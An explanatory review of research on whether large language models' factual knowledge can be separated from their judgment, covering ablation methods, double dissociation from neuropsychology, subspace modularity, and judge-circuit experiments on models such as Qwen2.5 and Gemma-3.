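# Separating world knowledge from judgment in large language models, and the role of modular architecture

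## What does it mean to keep a model's knowledge and remove its judgment?

Training on billions of words gives a large language model a stock of facts and some capacity to assess text, which developers use to mark answers, rank replies and check claims. World knowledge here means facts about the world that a model can state or use when the prompt does not supply them. Judgment means the evaluation behind a verdict or score of how good, correct, acceptable or true a piece of text is. To find out whether the two abilities depend on the same parts of the model, researchers mainly use ablation, in which they switch off or overwrite some parts and test which abilities suffer.

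Answering "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" takes both knowledge and judgment. The model has to recall the fact, compare the claim with it, and decide whether the claim is true. If the two abilities depend on different parts of the model, ablating the part used for judgment could leave a model that still completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" but agrees as readily that the capital is Sydney as that it is Canberra.

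The answer matters to engineers because many systems now depend on automatic graders. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, list benchmark scoring, content moderation and reward modelling (producing the scores from which another model learns) as uses for these graders. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used a language model to mark more than four million answers. If models judge with components separate from those that hold their knowledge, engineers could repair a bad grader without altering its facts; otherwise, every repair puts that knowledge at risk. But separability would also mean that pruning, editing or further training might damage a model's judgment while leaving its recall of facts intact, and a test of recall would miss the damage.

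### From a question to the next word

The transformer is the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and these components do not replace the vector they receive. Each computes an update and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe the running vector, or residual stream, as a shared channel that all components read from and write to. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this:

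h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h denotes the running vectors as they enter the layer, and h″ denotes them as they leave it. Each component adds its output to these vectors, so the final vectors equal the initial ones plus the outputs of all the components. An experimenter can therefore set one component's output to zero and run the rest, although the later components then receive an input unlike any in training.

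Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head computes a "query" vector for the position it is updating and takes its dot product with a "key" vector from that position and each earlier one. It divides the results by the square root of the number of dimensions in these vectors and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds the weighted sum of the "value" vectors from those positions to the stream. An MLP works on a single position, expanding its vector, applying a nonlinear function and compressing the result. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and an MLP combines them into a representation of the landmark.

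After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the Canberra question, a capable model puts most of the probability on "Yes". The model produces longer answers by repeating this procedure for each token.

How a fact gets into that final vector is partly understood. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the process in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two small, old models, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". If their account is applied to the prompt "The capital of Australia is", early MLPs add many associated attributes to the vector at "Australia", and information about the relation, "capital", moves to the last position. Attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation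 to extract the matching attribute from the enriched vector. When they blocked the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the predicted word fell by up to 60%.

Attention heads can store facts as well as move them, so the common summary "MLPs store facts and heads move them" is slightly too simple. Geva and colleagues found that the heads that extract attributes often held subject-attribute pairs in their own weights, so ablating only heads can still remove facts.

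### Recall, verification and expression

The Canberra question involves three operations. Recall is producing a fact without a candidate answer to assess, as in completing the sentence about Australia's capital. Verification is deciding whether a given claim or candidate answer is right. Expression is putting that verdict into the form the prompt requires, such as "Yes", "True", option B, or 5 out of 5.

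The evidence fits poorly with the idea that verification is recall followed by a comparison. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested models on the same facts in several formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. They followed one open model, OLMo-3-7B, through 105 saved stages of training. If every format drew on a single store, a fact the model could supply in one format should have been available in any other format it had already learned to handle, but in 47.9% of the testable cases it was not.

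Researchers searched fully trained OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models for small sets of attention heads and individual MLP neurons that serve one fact in one format. For facts about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a set cut accuracy on the targeted fact and format by between 29% and 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. Because the search favored sets that left everything else intact, the result shows that separable sets exist but gives less evidence about how much of a fact's storage they cover.

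Verification was the hardest format to isolate. It scored 0.25 on a scale where 0 means that an ablation destroys its target and affects nothing else, while formats that require the model to produce the answer averaged 0.11. Facts that a model first handled as multiple choice or true-or-false questions also carried over poorly to open questions and completions. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that picking out an answer takes less knowledge than producing it. For example, a model might answer "Yes" when asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia because it loosely associates the two, but still complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney".

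A model can also fail to recall a fact it still stores. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, frontier models at the time, reproduced 95–98% of the facts when the prompt included the original surrounding text. Without intermediate reasoning, they could not reliably recall 25–33% of the facts across reworded and reversed questions. For example, a model may name the club where the band Oasis played its first gig, but fail to name the band when given the club. Models did no worse on reversed questions when these were multiple choice. So if recall drops after a component is ablated, the model may still store the fact but have more difficulty retrieving it.

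A model can also form a judgment but fail to express it reliably. Feldhus and colleagues showed Gemma-3-12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked simply whether they were similar. A 3 does not strictly contradict a "No", and one pair proves little, but other researchers have observed the same kind of inconsistency in models' behaviour. Feldhus and colleagues propose that a shared set of components, which they name the Latent Evaluator, computes a stable assessment, and that later components translate it unreliably into the requested token. If they are right, a model that has lost only the translation step will look like one that cannot judge when it is tested in a single format.

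### What the tests measure

The same paper contains the most direct experiments on whether a model can lose its judgment and keep its knowledge, so its tests largely define the two terms in practice. It uses four datasets for knowledge and five for judgment.

| Dataset | What the model receives | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | | |
| MMLU | An exam question with four options | The right option |
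| PopQA, as completions | "The capital of X is" | The missing fact |
| StrategyQA | A question that needs unstated reasoning steps | Yes or no |
| CREAK | A claim about a named person, place or thing | True or false |
| **Judgment** | | |
| CoLA | One sentence | How grammatical it is, 1–5 |
| MultiNLI | A premise and a hypothesis | How consistent the two are, 1–5 |
| STS-B | Two sentences | How similar in meaning they are, 1–5 |
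| Yelp | A customer review | How positive it is, 1–5 |
| RewardBench | A user's request and a reply | How helpful and aligned the reply is, 1–5 |

MMLU comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students collected its questions, which cover 57 subjects, from freely available sources, including practice material for medical licensing exams. The test set has about 14,000 questions, according to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit paper that uses it. Feldhus and colleagues used three of the subjects, clinical knowledge, physics and abstract algebra, though abstract algebra is hardly knowledge of the world.

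PopQA, introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), turns entries from the database Wikidata into questions and measures each fact's popularity by Wikipedia page views. StrategyQA questions require a model to combine facts. To answer whether Aristotle used a laptop, the example in the title of the paper that introduced the dataset, the model has to bring together when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. CREAK contains about 13,000 claims on 2,700 entities, according to *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025). Some are matters of record, such as the false claim that François Mitterrand became a Texas senator. Others need common sense. *CREAK* (2021) includes the true claim that Harry Potter can teach classes on flying a broomstick, which no reference work is likely to state.

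Three of the four knowledge tests are verification tests. They present a claim or a set of candidates and require a choice, so a lower score could mean that the model lost a fact or lost the ability to choose. Feldhus and colleagues acknowledge this and added the PopQA completions because a completion gives the model nothing to assess. Guessing also complicates the scores, since it yields about 25% on MMLU and about 50% on yes-or-no questions. Gemma-3-27B scored near chance on StrategyQA (50.5%) before any ablation, so the test cannot show whether ablation damaged that model.

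The researchers mostly measure judgment by the model's expected rating, which is the sum of each possible rating multiplied by the probability the model gives it. A model that puts 60% on "5" and 40% on "4" has an expected rating of 4.6. The inputs come in pairs with opposite correct answers, such as a five-star and a one-star review, or sentence pairs that people scored as very similar and very dissimilar. This contrast makes the signal easy to trace, but it also means that the experiments mainly test whether a model can tell clearly good from clearly bad, and rarely cover the middling cases where human graders are most useful.

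The judgment tests also require knowledge. Rating the helpfulness of a medical reply, for example, requires some medical knowledge. Even if a wholly separate part of the model did the evaluating, removing enough facts should make some ratings less accurate.

The largest omission is judgment in the everyday sense, such as knowing when to hold back, whose word to trust and which risks are worth running. None of the nine datasets tests this. Feldhus and colleagues also leave open how models handle highly subjective or culturally biased evaluations. In these experiments, a model "without judgment" is one whose ratings no longer follow the content of the text. The ratings don't show whether it would also act rashly or indiscreetly.

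### Designed modules, emergent modules and model families

A network is modular, as the term is used here, if some of its parts serve one ability and damaging them does little harm to other abilities. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of modularity in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*. In "architectural modularity", the designers build the division in, for instance by attaching a separate memory to a transformer or letting it call a calculator. "Emergent modularity" arises in training, when the data and the training objective lead parts of a uniform network to specialise.

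Some designs are only partly modular. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative MLPs in a layer and sends each token to only a few of them. Its designers create the separate MLPs, but training determines what each one learns, and nothing guarantees that facts and judgment will end up in different ones.

Ordinary language models have no separate component for judgment. Mahowald and colleagues were concerned with a different division, between command of linguistic form and the use of language in the world. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) starts from the observation that current models have no explicit split of that kind either, and treats it as an open question whether one has emerged anyway. Feldhus and colleagues describe some of their models as "architecturally modular", but nobody designed a judging part into those models,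 so any modularity in them is emergent.

The word "architecture" causes a second confusion. Strictly, it refers to a model's design, including the number of layers, the kind of attention and how the MLPs work. Barez and colleagues' examples of how designs vary include the grouped-query attention in Llama 3, a variant of the standard attention module. Models in a family, such as Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 or Gemma-3, broadly share a design, but they also share a developer, a body of training data and a recipe for post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Feldhus and colleagues found that the effects of removing the judging components differ between families, and their list of possible causes includes pretraining data and post-training as well as features of the design. To attribute the difference to architecture, someone would have to train models on the same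 data with the same recipe and vary only the design.

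## What can switching off part of a network prove?

Suppose a researcher switches off twenty attention heads, and the model then grades answers badly but still completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". This result doesn't by itself show that those heads do the judging, because removing almost any twenty heads might have the same effect, or grading might be easier to disrupt than recall. Neuropsychologists, who infer the structure of the mind from the effects of brain damage, have argued over such problems for decades, and much of what they worked out applies to networks.

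### Three ways to switch off a component

Every ablation method replaces the vector that a component adds to the residual stream, then runs the rest of the model as usual. The methods differ in what they replace the vector with.

Zero-ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Suppose an attention head writes 11 along some direction when a review is favourable and 9 when it is hostile. Only the difference between these values encodes the verdict, but during training the later layers have adapted to a value near 10. Replacing the output with zero removes this baseline as well as the verdict, so those layers may malfunction on tasks unrelated to reviews.

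Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference texts, which is 10 in this example. The later layers still receive the constant part of the output and lose only the part that varies from text to text. The choice of reference texts matters, because an average over reviews still carries the information that the text is a review, while an average over general text largely removes it. The average can also be a value that the head never produces on real text. If the head only outputs 9 or 11, the nonlinear layers may respond oddly to a 10.

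Resampling ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input. The component does produce the inserted value, but that value may clash with the rest of the stream, which still reflects the original text. The replacement can also add misleading information. Inserting the 9 from a hostile review into a run on a favourable one makes the head push towards the wrong verdict, and accuracy can fall below chance. A drop in accuracy under both mean and resampling ablation is therefore better evidence about a component's role than a drop under zero-ablation alone.

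### Random controls and the chance floor

A large drop in accuracy does not show that the chosen components are special. The random control applies the same ablation to an equal number of randomly chosen components of the same type. If ablating twenty chosen heads lowers accuracy by 30 points and ablating twenty random heads lowers it by 28, the experiment has mostly measured the effect of losing any twenty heads. One random set is not enough, because random sets vary. With 19 random sets, a chosen set that was no different from them would cause the largest drop of the 20 only one time in 20.

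Random controls can also be too lenient. If a search favours heads that write large vectors, switching off random heads that write small ones will look harmless by comparison. The comparison is fairer when the random heads come from the same layers and have outputs of similar size.

Because guessing earns 25% on four-option questions but 50% on balanced yes-or-no questions, equal drops on the two are not equally serious. To compare them, an experimenter can calculate how much of the model's advantage over guessing has gone:

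share lost = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

If a model's accuracy falls from 85% to 55%, it has lost half of its above-chance accuracy on four-option questions (30/60) and 86% on yes-or-no questions (30/35). On completions, where guessing scores almost nothing, it has lost 35% (30/85).

### Why one dissociation is not enough

A single dissociation is damage that impairs one ability and spares another. In a double dissociation, different damage also impairs the second ability and spares the first. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the double dissociation in 1955 because a single dissociation might only mean that one ability is more vulnerable than the other. These invented scores, all on four-option questions, show how that can happen.

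| | Fact questions | Grading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 95% | 85% |
| Light damage to a shared pool of components | 93% | 55% |
| Heavy damage to the same pool | 35% | 45% |
| Damage to other components | 60% | 84% |

Suppose every component in the pool serves both tasks, but grading is harder and needs more of them. Light damage could then lower the grading score by 30 points and the facts score by 2, although no component is specialised for judging. Tim Shallice, a neuropsychologist, gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this pattern doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for each.

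The last row shows the reverse pattern, with a drop of 35 points on facts and 1 on grading. Shrinking the shared pool can't explain that result if it always lowers grading scores first.

Damage to a single resource that both tasks use can look like a double dissociation. After light damage the model does better on facts than on grading, and after heavy damage it does better on grading than on facts, because fact questions tolerate light damage and then collapse. Davies's *Double Dissociation*, a philosopher's account of how neuropsychologists reason, sets out Shallice's remedy, which is to compare the two damaged systems on each task. The heavily damaged model is worse than the lightly damaged one at both tasks. The lightly damaged model does better than the model in the last row on facts (93% to 60%) but worse on grading (55% to 84%). A single resource cannot produce this crossover if losing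 more of it never helps, because the model with more left would do at least as well on both tasks.

This kind of evidence from two patients with memory disorders changed how psychologists thought about memory. H.M. could repeat six digits but could not form long-term memories of new events. K.F. could repeat only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Psychologists in the 1960s widely believed that memories reach the long-term store through the short-term one, and Shallice recalled saying, when he first heard of K.F., that such a case "was theoretically impossible". Together, the two cases persuaded psychologists to take seriously models with a separate route into long-term memory.

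### A patient who kept his knowledge and made ruinous decisions

The closest human parallel to a model with knowledge and no judgment is a patient known as E.V.R. When he was 35, surgery for a brain tumour damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes. He had been prudent and responsible, but after the surgery he fell out of work because he was unreliable and disorganised, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, saw his marriage end, and had to move in with his parents (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017, *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*). *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reports that he invested all his savings in the business despite warnings from family and friends, and that his partner was a former co-worker whom their company had fired. He could also spend hours choosing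 a restaurant, driving to each to see how busy it was, and still not decide.

Yet he scored normally or better on nearly all the standard tests of language, intelligence and attention. In *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient*, Saver and Damasio (1991) reported that social knowledge had also survived in a patient with this kind of damage. So his problem did not seem to be that he had forgotten how people behave or what consequences usually follow.

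This is a single dissociation, and the difficulty argument applies to it. The problems in a test are defined, while running a business is open-ended and probably harder. Later researchers therefore tried more open-ended tasks. In one, patients had to complete a list of errands in a shopping centre, and poor performance was linked specifically to ventromedial damage. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw from four decks of cards, two of which lose money in the long run. A study of 344 people linked poor play most strongly to ventromedial damage, and poor executive function (roughly, planning and self-control) to damage in other frontal areas. This is close to a double dissociation between choosing by value and executive control, but it doesn't separate either from knowledge.

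Knowledge may not be wholly intact in such patients either. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* compared 20 patients with this damage to nine with damage higher on the outer side of the frontal lobes and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial group was worse than the volunteers at reading nonverbal expressions of emotion. E.V.R. may have been unusual, or the tests he took may have missed this skill. His case makes it plausible that a brain can lose sound decision-making while keeping a great deal of knowledge. But it concerns how he ran his life, and it gives little reason to expect that a language model's ratings of reviews will be separable from its knowledge of facts.

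### Double dissociations without modules

Even a proper double dissociation may not mean that each ability has its own module. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, used a small network that converted printed words into meanings. Its forward connections produced a first approximation, and its recurrent connections, which loop back, refined it. Removing 20% of the forward connections badly impaired abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the recurrent connections impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. Yet every connection took part in processing both kinds of word. The explanation in *Commentary on Thomas* is that the concrete words had more semantic features, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the forward ones.

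Bullinaria replies in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that the disagreement is mostly about terminology. Plaut damaged two pathways with different functions, so the double dissociation did reflect a real division in the network, though not one between concrete and abstract words. Similarly, if recall relied more on early processing and grading more on later refinement, two ablations could dissociate knowledge from judgment in a network with no part dedicated to either.

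In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) trained a network to form English plurals and past tenses through a single pathway, then made 1,065 copies of it, each missing a random 3% of its connections. Performance across the copies followed a skewed bell curve. Some copies were bad at irregular nouns and good at regular verbs, and others were the reverse, although all were equally damaged. Juola and Plunkett argue that neurologists may write up the patients at the extremes of such a curve and mistake them for evidence of modules.

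Small numbers probably explain part of this spread. The undamaged network got only 20 irregular nouns right, so one extra error moved its score by 5% of that baseline. Bullinaria argues that, once such small-scale effects are removed, damage to networks without modules produces only single dissociations, with regular items surviving better than irregular ones. He allows an exception when frequency is confounded with regularity, since common irregular words and rare regular words can then show a double dissociation even without modules. The same confound could affect an experiment that compares famous facts with unusual grading tasks.

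A larger experiment indicates how rare these accidents are. In *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology*, Plunkett and Bandelow again argue that a system whose tasks share resources can show double dissociations. They made 13,720 random lesions to a single-route network, each removing 1% of the connections. Their strictest criterion counted an ability as intact at 95% of its original level and impaired at 50%. 126 of the lesions then spared regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, and one did the opposite. The chance that two lesions picked at random form a double dissociation is therefore 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720), or about 1.3 in a million.

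Davies uses this figure to argue that a double dissociation is evidence and was never a proof. Scientists infer the best explanation of a result, and the result shifts the odds between explanations:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result with separate parts / probability with one shared system)

Suppose a double dissociation is ten times more likely if a system has separate parts than if it doesn't, and other evidence had put the odds at 20 to 1 against separate parts. Observing a double dissociation changes the odds to 2 to 1 against. Chater, a cognitive scientist, is more sceptical. He holds that double dissociation is not reliable as a general principle for uncovering cognitive structure, so each case has to be judged on its merits. In practice, his position is close to the view that a double dissociation should be weighed alongside other evidence.

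Unlike neurologists, researchers who work on language models can repeat a lesion exactly and test it on thousands of new items. They can also search through thousands of sets of components, which makes it more tempting to report the most striking one, even though its effect may look large partly by chance. If they choose the components on one set of examples and measure the damage on another, the part due to chance should mostly disappear.

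### Compensation and rival circuits

Ablation can also hide a component's role, because later components receive a different input and may change their outputs in ways that make up for the loss. Suppose one head adds 2 to the score for "Yes", and a later head that normally adds nothing adds 1.5 when the first is missing. Ablating the first head lowers the score by only 0.5, so it looks unimportant. An experimenter can reveal the compensation by holding the later head at its original output, so that the score falls by the full 2, or by ablating both heads together.

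Brains may compensate too. Messimeris and colleagues found that patients with ventromedial damage can still make decisions readily, with only small inconsistencies in their choices, and suggest that other regions, including the ventral striatum, take over some of the damaged area's functions. Compensation can create a false dissociation. If recall has backups and grading has none, ablating components that serve both will damage only grading. So if a model still recalls facts after ablation, that is weak evidence that the ablated components played no part in recall.

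The explanation may also not be unique. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, enumerated candidate explanations for the behaviour of tiny networks that compute logical functions. They found that several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. This problem could be more or less severe in larger networks. But researchers who find a set of components that accounts for a model's ratings, such as the proposed Latent Evaluator, still have to ask whether a different set would account for them equally well.

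### Modules that cut across neurons

The argument so far has assumed that a module is a set of components. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) argues that this definition is too narrow. For example, if one neuron carries facts + judgment and another carries facts − judgment, switching off either damages both abilities. But their sum depends only on facts and their difference only on judgment, so an experimenter can remove judgment alone by removing the difference.

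Saha and colleagues multiply the vector of activity h by a matrix Q and divide the result into one block for each of two abilities and a block for everything else. They distinguish three levels of modularity by what they allow Q to do:

- At the level of single units, Q may only reorder the neurons, so each neuron belongs to one block.
- At the orthogonal level, Q may rotate the space, as in the example with two neurons. The abilities then occupy directions at right angles to each other.
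- At the linear level, Q may be any invertible matrix that does not stretch some directions too much more than others. The directions no longer have to be at right angles.

The levels are nested, because a reordering is a special case of an orthogonal map, which is a special case of an invertible one. To test a division, the researchers set one block to zero, convert back to ordinary neurons and run the network. They score the outcome with a double-dissociation index:

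DDI = max( min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0 )

Here S₁ and S₂ are the drops in accuracy on each task when the ablation targets that task, and C₁ and C₂ are the drops when it targets the other task. The index is the smaller intended effect minus the larger side effect. For light damage and damage to other components in the invented table, it is min(0.30, 0.35) − max(0.02, 0.01) = 0.28. For light and heavy damage to the same pool, it is zero, because the heavy damage lowers accuracy by 40 points on the task it does not target. Any positive score implies the crossover that Shallice asked for.

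They applied the index to small recurrent networks of 256 units trained on 11 tasks. The two tasks they compared most closely, pointing away from a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger, have no computation in common. Some networks used softplus as each unit's nonlinear function, and others used tanh.

| Level | DDI, softplus networks | DDI, tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
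| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks appear completely entangled under the usual test of switching off units, but the wider search finds a clear double dissociation in them. The networks had the same tasks and size but different activation functions, so this is a rare case in which a design choice seems to change how modules form.

A flexible enough Q might produce a split that the network doesn't have. Saha and colleagues checked this on networks that had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The learned matrices reached an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random matrices with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for matrices learned from shuffled answers. For pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, the index also stayed below 0.06 at the linear level, even with the most favourable settings. These controls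 make it unlikely that the method finds modules where none exist.

The evidence for language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues separated grammar from meaning in GPT-2 XL and two small Pythia models, but they tested the division by retrieval, checking whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in each subspace shared its grammar or its meaning. They did not remove either subspace and measure what the model could no longer do. That test matters because a network can carry information along a direction without depending on that direction for its answer, as their own motion-and-colour networks show. Single directions accounted for about 77% of the variance in the strength of the motion signal and 76% for the colour signal, but removing any one of them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

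Ablating whole attention heads and MLPs can therefore miss a separation between knowledge and judgment. Even if every such ablation damages both abilities, they may still occupy different subspaces of the same components.

### What a convincing test needs

- Mean or resampling ablation, with zero-ablation at most as a supplement.
- Many random controls, matched to the chosen components in number, type, layer and size of output.
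- Tasks on which the intact model scores well above chance, matched as far as possible in difficulty, answer format and how common their content is.
- Two ablations with opposite effects, each leaving the model better than the other does on one of the tasks.
- Separate examples for choosing the components and for measuring the damage.
- A check for backups and for other circuits that explain the behaviour equally well.
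- A search for separable subspaces, with its own random and shuffled controls, before anyone concludes that the abilities are entangled.

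## Which parts of a model do the judging?

Before researchers can switch off the parts of a model that judge, they have to find them among many candidates. Feldhus and colleagues searched five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B) for a judge circuit, a small set of connections between components that accounts for the rating a model gives. When they traced a single grammar task through Gemma-3-12B, they had about 1.46 million connections to consider.

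### How the search works

The search starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in the text the model has to judge. For example, one prompt might contain "The cat sat on the mat" and the other "The cat sat mat on the". Both then ask how grammatically acceptable the sentence is on a scale of 1 to 5, and end with "Rating:". Any difference in the model's activity therefore comes from the sentences. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. The researchers label one prompt in each pair "clean" and the other "corrupted". The clean prompt deserves the higher rating in half the pairs and the lower rating in the rest.

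Next they calculate each prompt's expected rating (EV), the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. If the good sentence has an EV of 4.5 and the bad one 1.5, the circuit has to account for the 3-point gap.

The most direct way to find the responsible connections would be to run the model on the corrupted prompt, replace the signal on one connection with its value from the clean prompt, and see how far the EV moves. Repeating this 1.46 million times for every pair would take too long, so the researchers estimate the result instead. For a connection from a sender S to a receiver R at the same position in the text, the estimate is:

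score(S → R) = m × (S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R

The bracket contains the difference between the sender's output vectors in the two runs. The gradient ∇R is the rate at which the EV changes with each number entering the receiver. If the sender's outputs differ by 0.5 along some direction, and the EV rises by 0.8 points per unit in that direction, the connection scores 0.4. The factor m is +1 when the clean prompt has the higher EV and −1 when it has the lower. Without m, scores from prompt pairs with opposite EV differences would cancel out when the researchers combine them.

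Attention heads also move information between positions, and for these connections the formula includes the attention weight A:

score(V → Z) = m × A × (V_clean − V_corrupted) · ∇Z

Here V is the value vector at the source position and Z is the head's output at the destination. Such connections matter for a task like entailment, where the model rates whether a hypothesis follows from a premise and has to compare words in two sentences. The method, Position-aware Edge Attribution Patching (PEAP), scores every connection with one forward and one backward pass per pair. It is fast because it assumes that effects are proportional to the size of the change. A connection whose effect levels off or reverses can therefore get a misleading score, so the ranking needs to be checked by actual replacement.

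Feldhus and colleagues keep the 200 connections with the largest scores as the circuit for each task. They then repeat the search on the same texts with a yes-or-no question in place of the rating question. The connections that appear in both circuits make up the Latent Evaluator:

Latent Evaluator = rating circuit ∩ yes/no circuit

They call the remaining connections in each circuit Task Formatters, and propose that these turn the assessment into a number or a word. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed in Gemma-3-12B's grammar circuits, nine served only ratings, five served only yes-or-no answers and three served both.

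The overlap is a sensible place to look for judging, but it can also contain anything else that both formats need, such as a component that detects odd word order. In Gemma-3-12B, the three shared heads are in the last three of the model's 48 layers and mostly carry information from the end of the instruction to the position where the answer appears. They therefore seem more likely to pass on a judgment than to make it. The labels also depend on the task. Four heads labeled as rating formatters for grammar are labeled as shared evaluators for sentence similarity.

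### Testing the circuit

To check a circuit, the researchers run the model on the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's connections to their clean values. They measure how much of the gap this closes:

recovery = (EV_restored − EV_corrupted) / (EV_clean − EV_corrupted)

If the two EVs are 4.5 and 1.5, a restored run that reaches 4.2 has recovered 2.7 of the 3 points between them, or 90%. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the gap in the median pair, while restoring randomly chosen connections recovered almost nothing. When Gemma-3-27B rated the helpfulness of replies, restoring five connections was enough.

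The four exceptions came from two models. In Gemma-3-12B, recovery stayed near zero on helpfulness and on customer reviews. In Llama-3.1-8B, it climbed more slowly on entailment and peaked at about 40% on reviews. Gemma-3-12B's failure on helpfulness is substantial because that task is the closest to what developers use automatic judges for.

The 200 connections carry the difference between a good text and a bad one, but high recovery does not mean they can judge by themselves. The rest of the model is still running, and it has to process the instruction and produce a number.

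If models have a general evaluator, circuits for different tasks should also overlap. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of items two circuits share by the number in either, so two sets of 200 connections with 100 in common overlap by 100/300, or 33%. In Gemma-3-12B, the components of the grammar and entailment circuits overlapped by 61%, and those of the grammar and helpfulness circuits by 49%. Individual connections overlapped less, by 16–42% across pairs of tasks. Noise in the search partly explains this lower overlap. When the researchers searched two halves of the same task's data separately, the top 100 connections overlapped by 65% for entailment, 35% for grammar and 22% for reviews. Random sets overlapped by less than 7%.

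The wording of the prompt also affected the circuits. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, circuits from reworded instructions overlapped with the originals by 53–75%. When the researchers also renamed labels in the prompt, such as changing "Sentence:" to "Input:", the overlap fell to 42–56%. Renaming a label doesn't change whether a sentence is grammatical, so part of each circuit must be specific to the template.

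A more serious problem is that another search method finds largely different connections. ACDC, an older technique, tests connections one at a time, running the model for each and discarding those that make little difference. This is so slow that Feldhus and colleagues could use it on only ten pairs from the entailment task, in two models. Its top 200 connections overlapped by 2–5% with those from PEAP and from a variant of PEAP that calculates the gradients differently. On the same ten pairs, PEAP and its variant overlapped with each other by 31% in Qwen2.5-7B and 21% in Gemma-3-12B.

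Even a 2% overlap is several times what chance would produce, the overlap in components was higher, at 14–31%, and ten pairs is a small sample. But the result looks like the problem that Méloux and colleagues demonstrated in tiny networks, where several circuits explain the same behaviour. There is fairly good evidence that judging depends on components in the middle and later layers, but poor evidence that it depends on a particular list of 200 connections.

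### Moving a judgment from one format to another

If the Latent Evaluator contains an assessment that doesn't depend on the answer format, that assessment should be transferable between prompts. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the evaluator's activations while a model gave a high rating, then inserted them into a run on a yes-or-no prompt about a bad text. For entailment, the prompt asked for one of three labels instead. The table gives the percentage of negative verdicts that became positive.

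| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Entailment | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Reviews | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Helpfulness | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |

\* 26 pairs or fewer

The transfer flipped at least 99% of verdicts on entailment, similarity and helpfulness in Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered "Yes" or "Entailment" and never "5", so the inserted activations did not simply make it repeat the token they had produced in the rating prompt. In Gemma-3-12B, the same procedure flipped only 3.7% of entailment verdicts, and most of the other results are closer to Gemma's than to Qwen2.5-7B's.

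Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the Task Formatters. They argue that the inserted signal spreads across the three entailment labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction) without making any of them the top answer. This doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-7B flips 99.1% of verdicts with the same three labels, or why Gemma-3-12B flips no review verdicts when the answer is yes or no. They also suggest that formatters in larger models accept less of the pattern from the rating prompt. On similarity, the flip rate falls from 100% in the smaller Qwen model to 5.1% in the larger one, but rises from 50.0% to 96.8% between the smaller and larger Gemma models.

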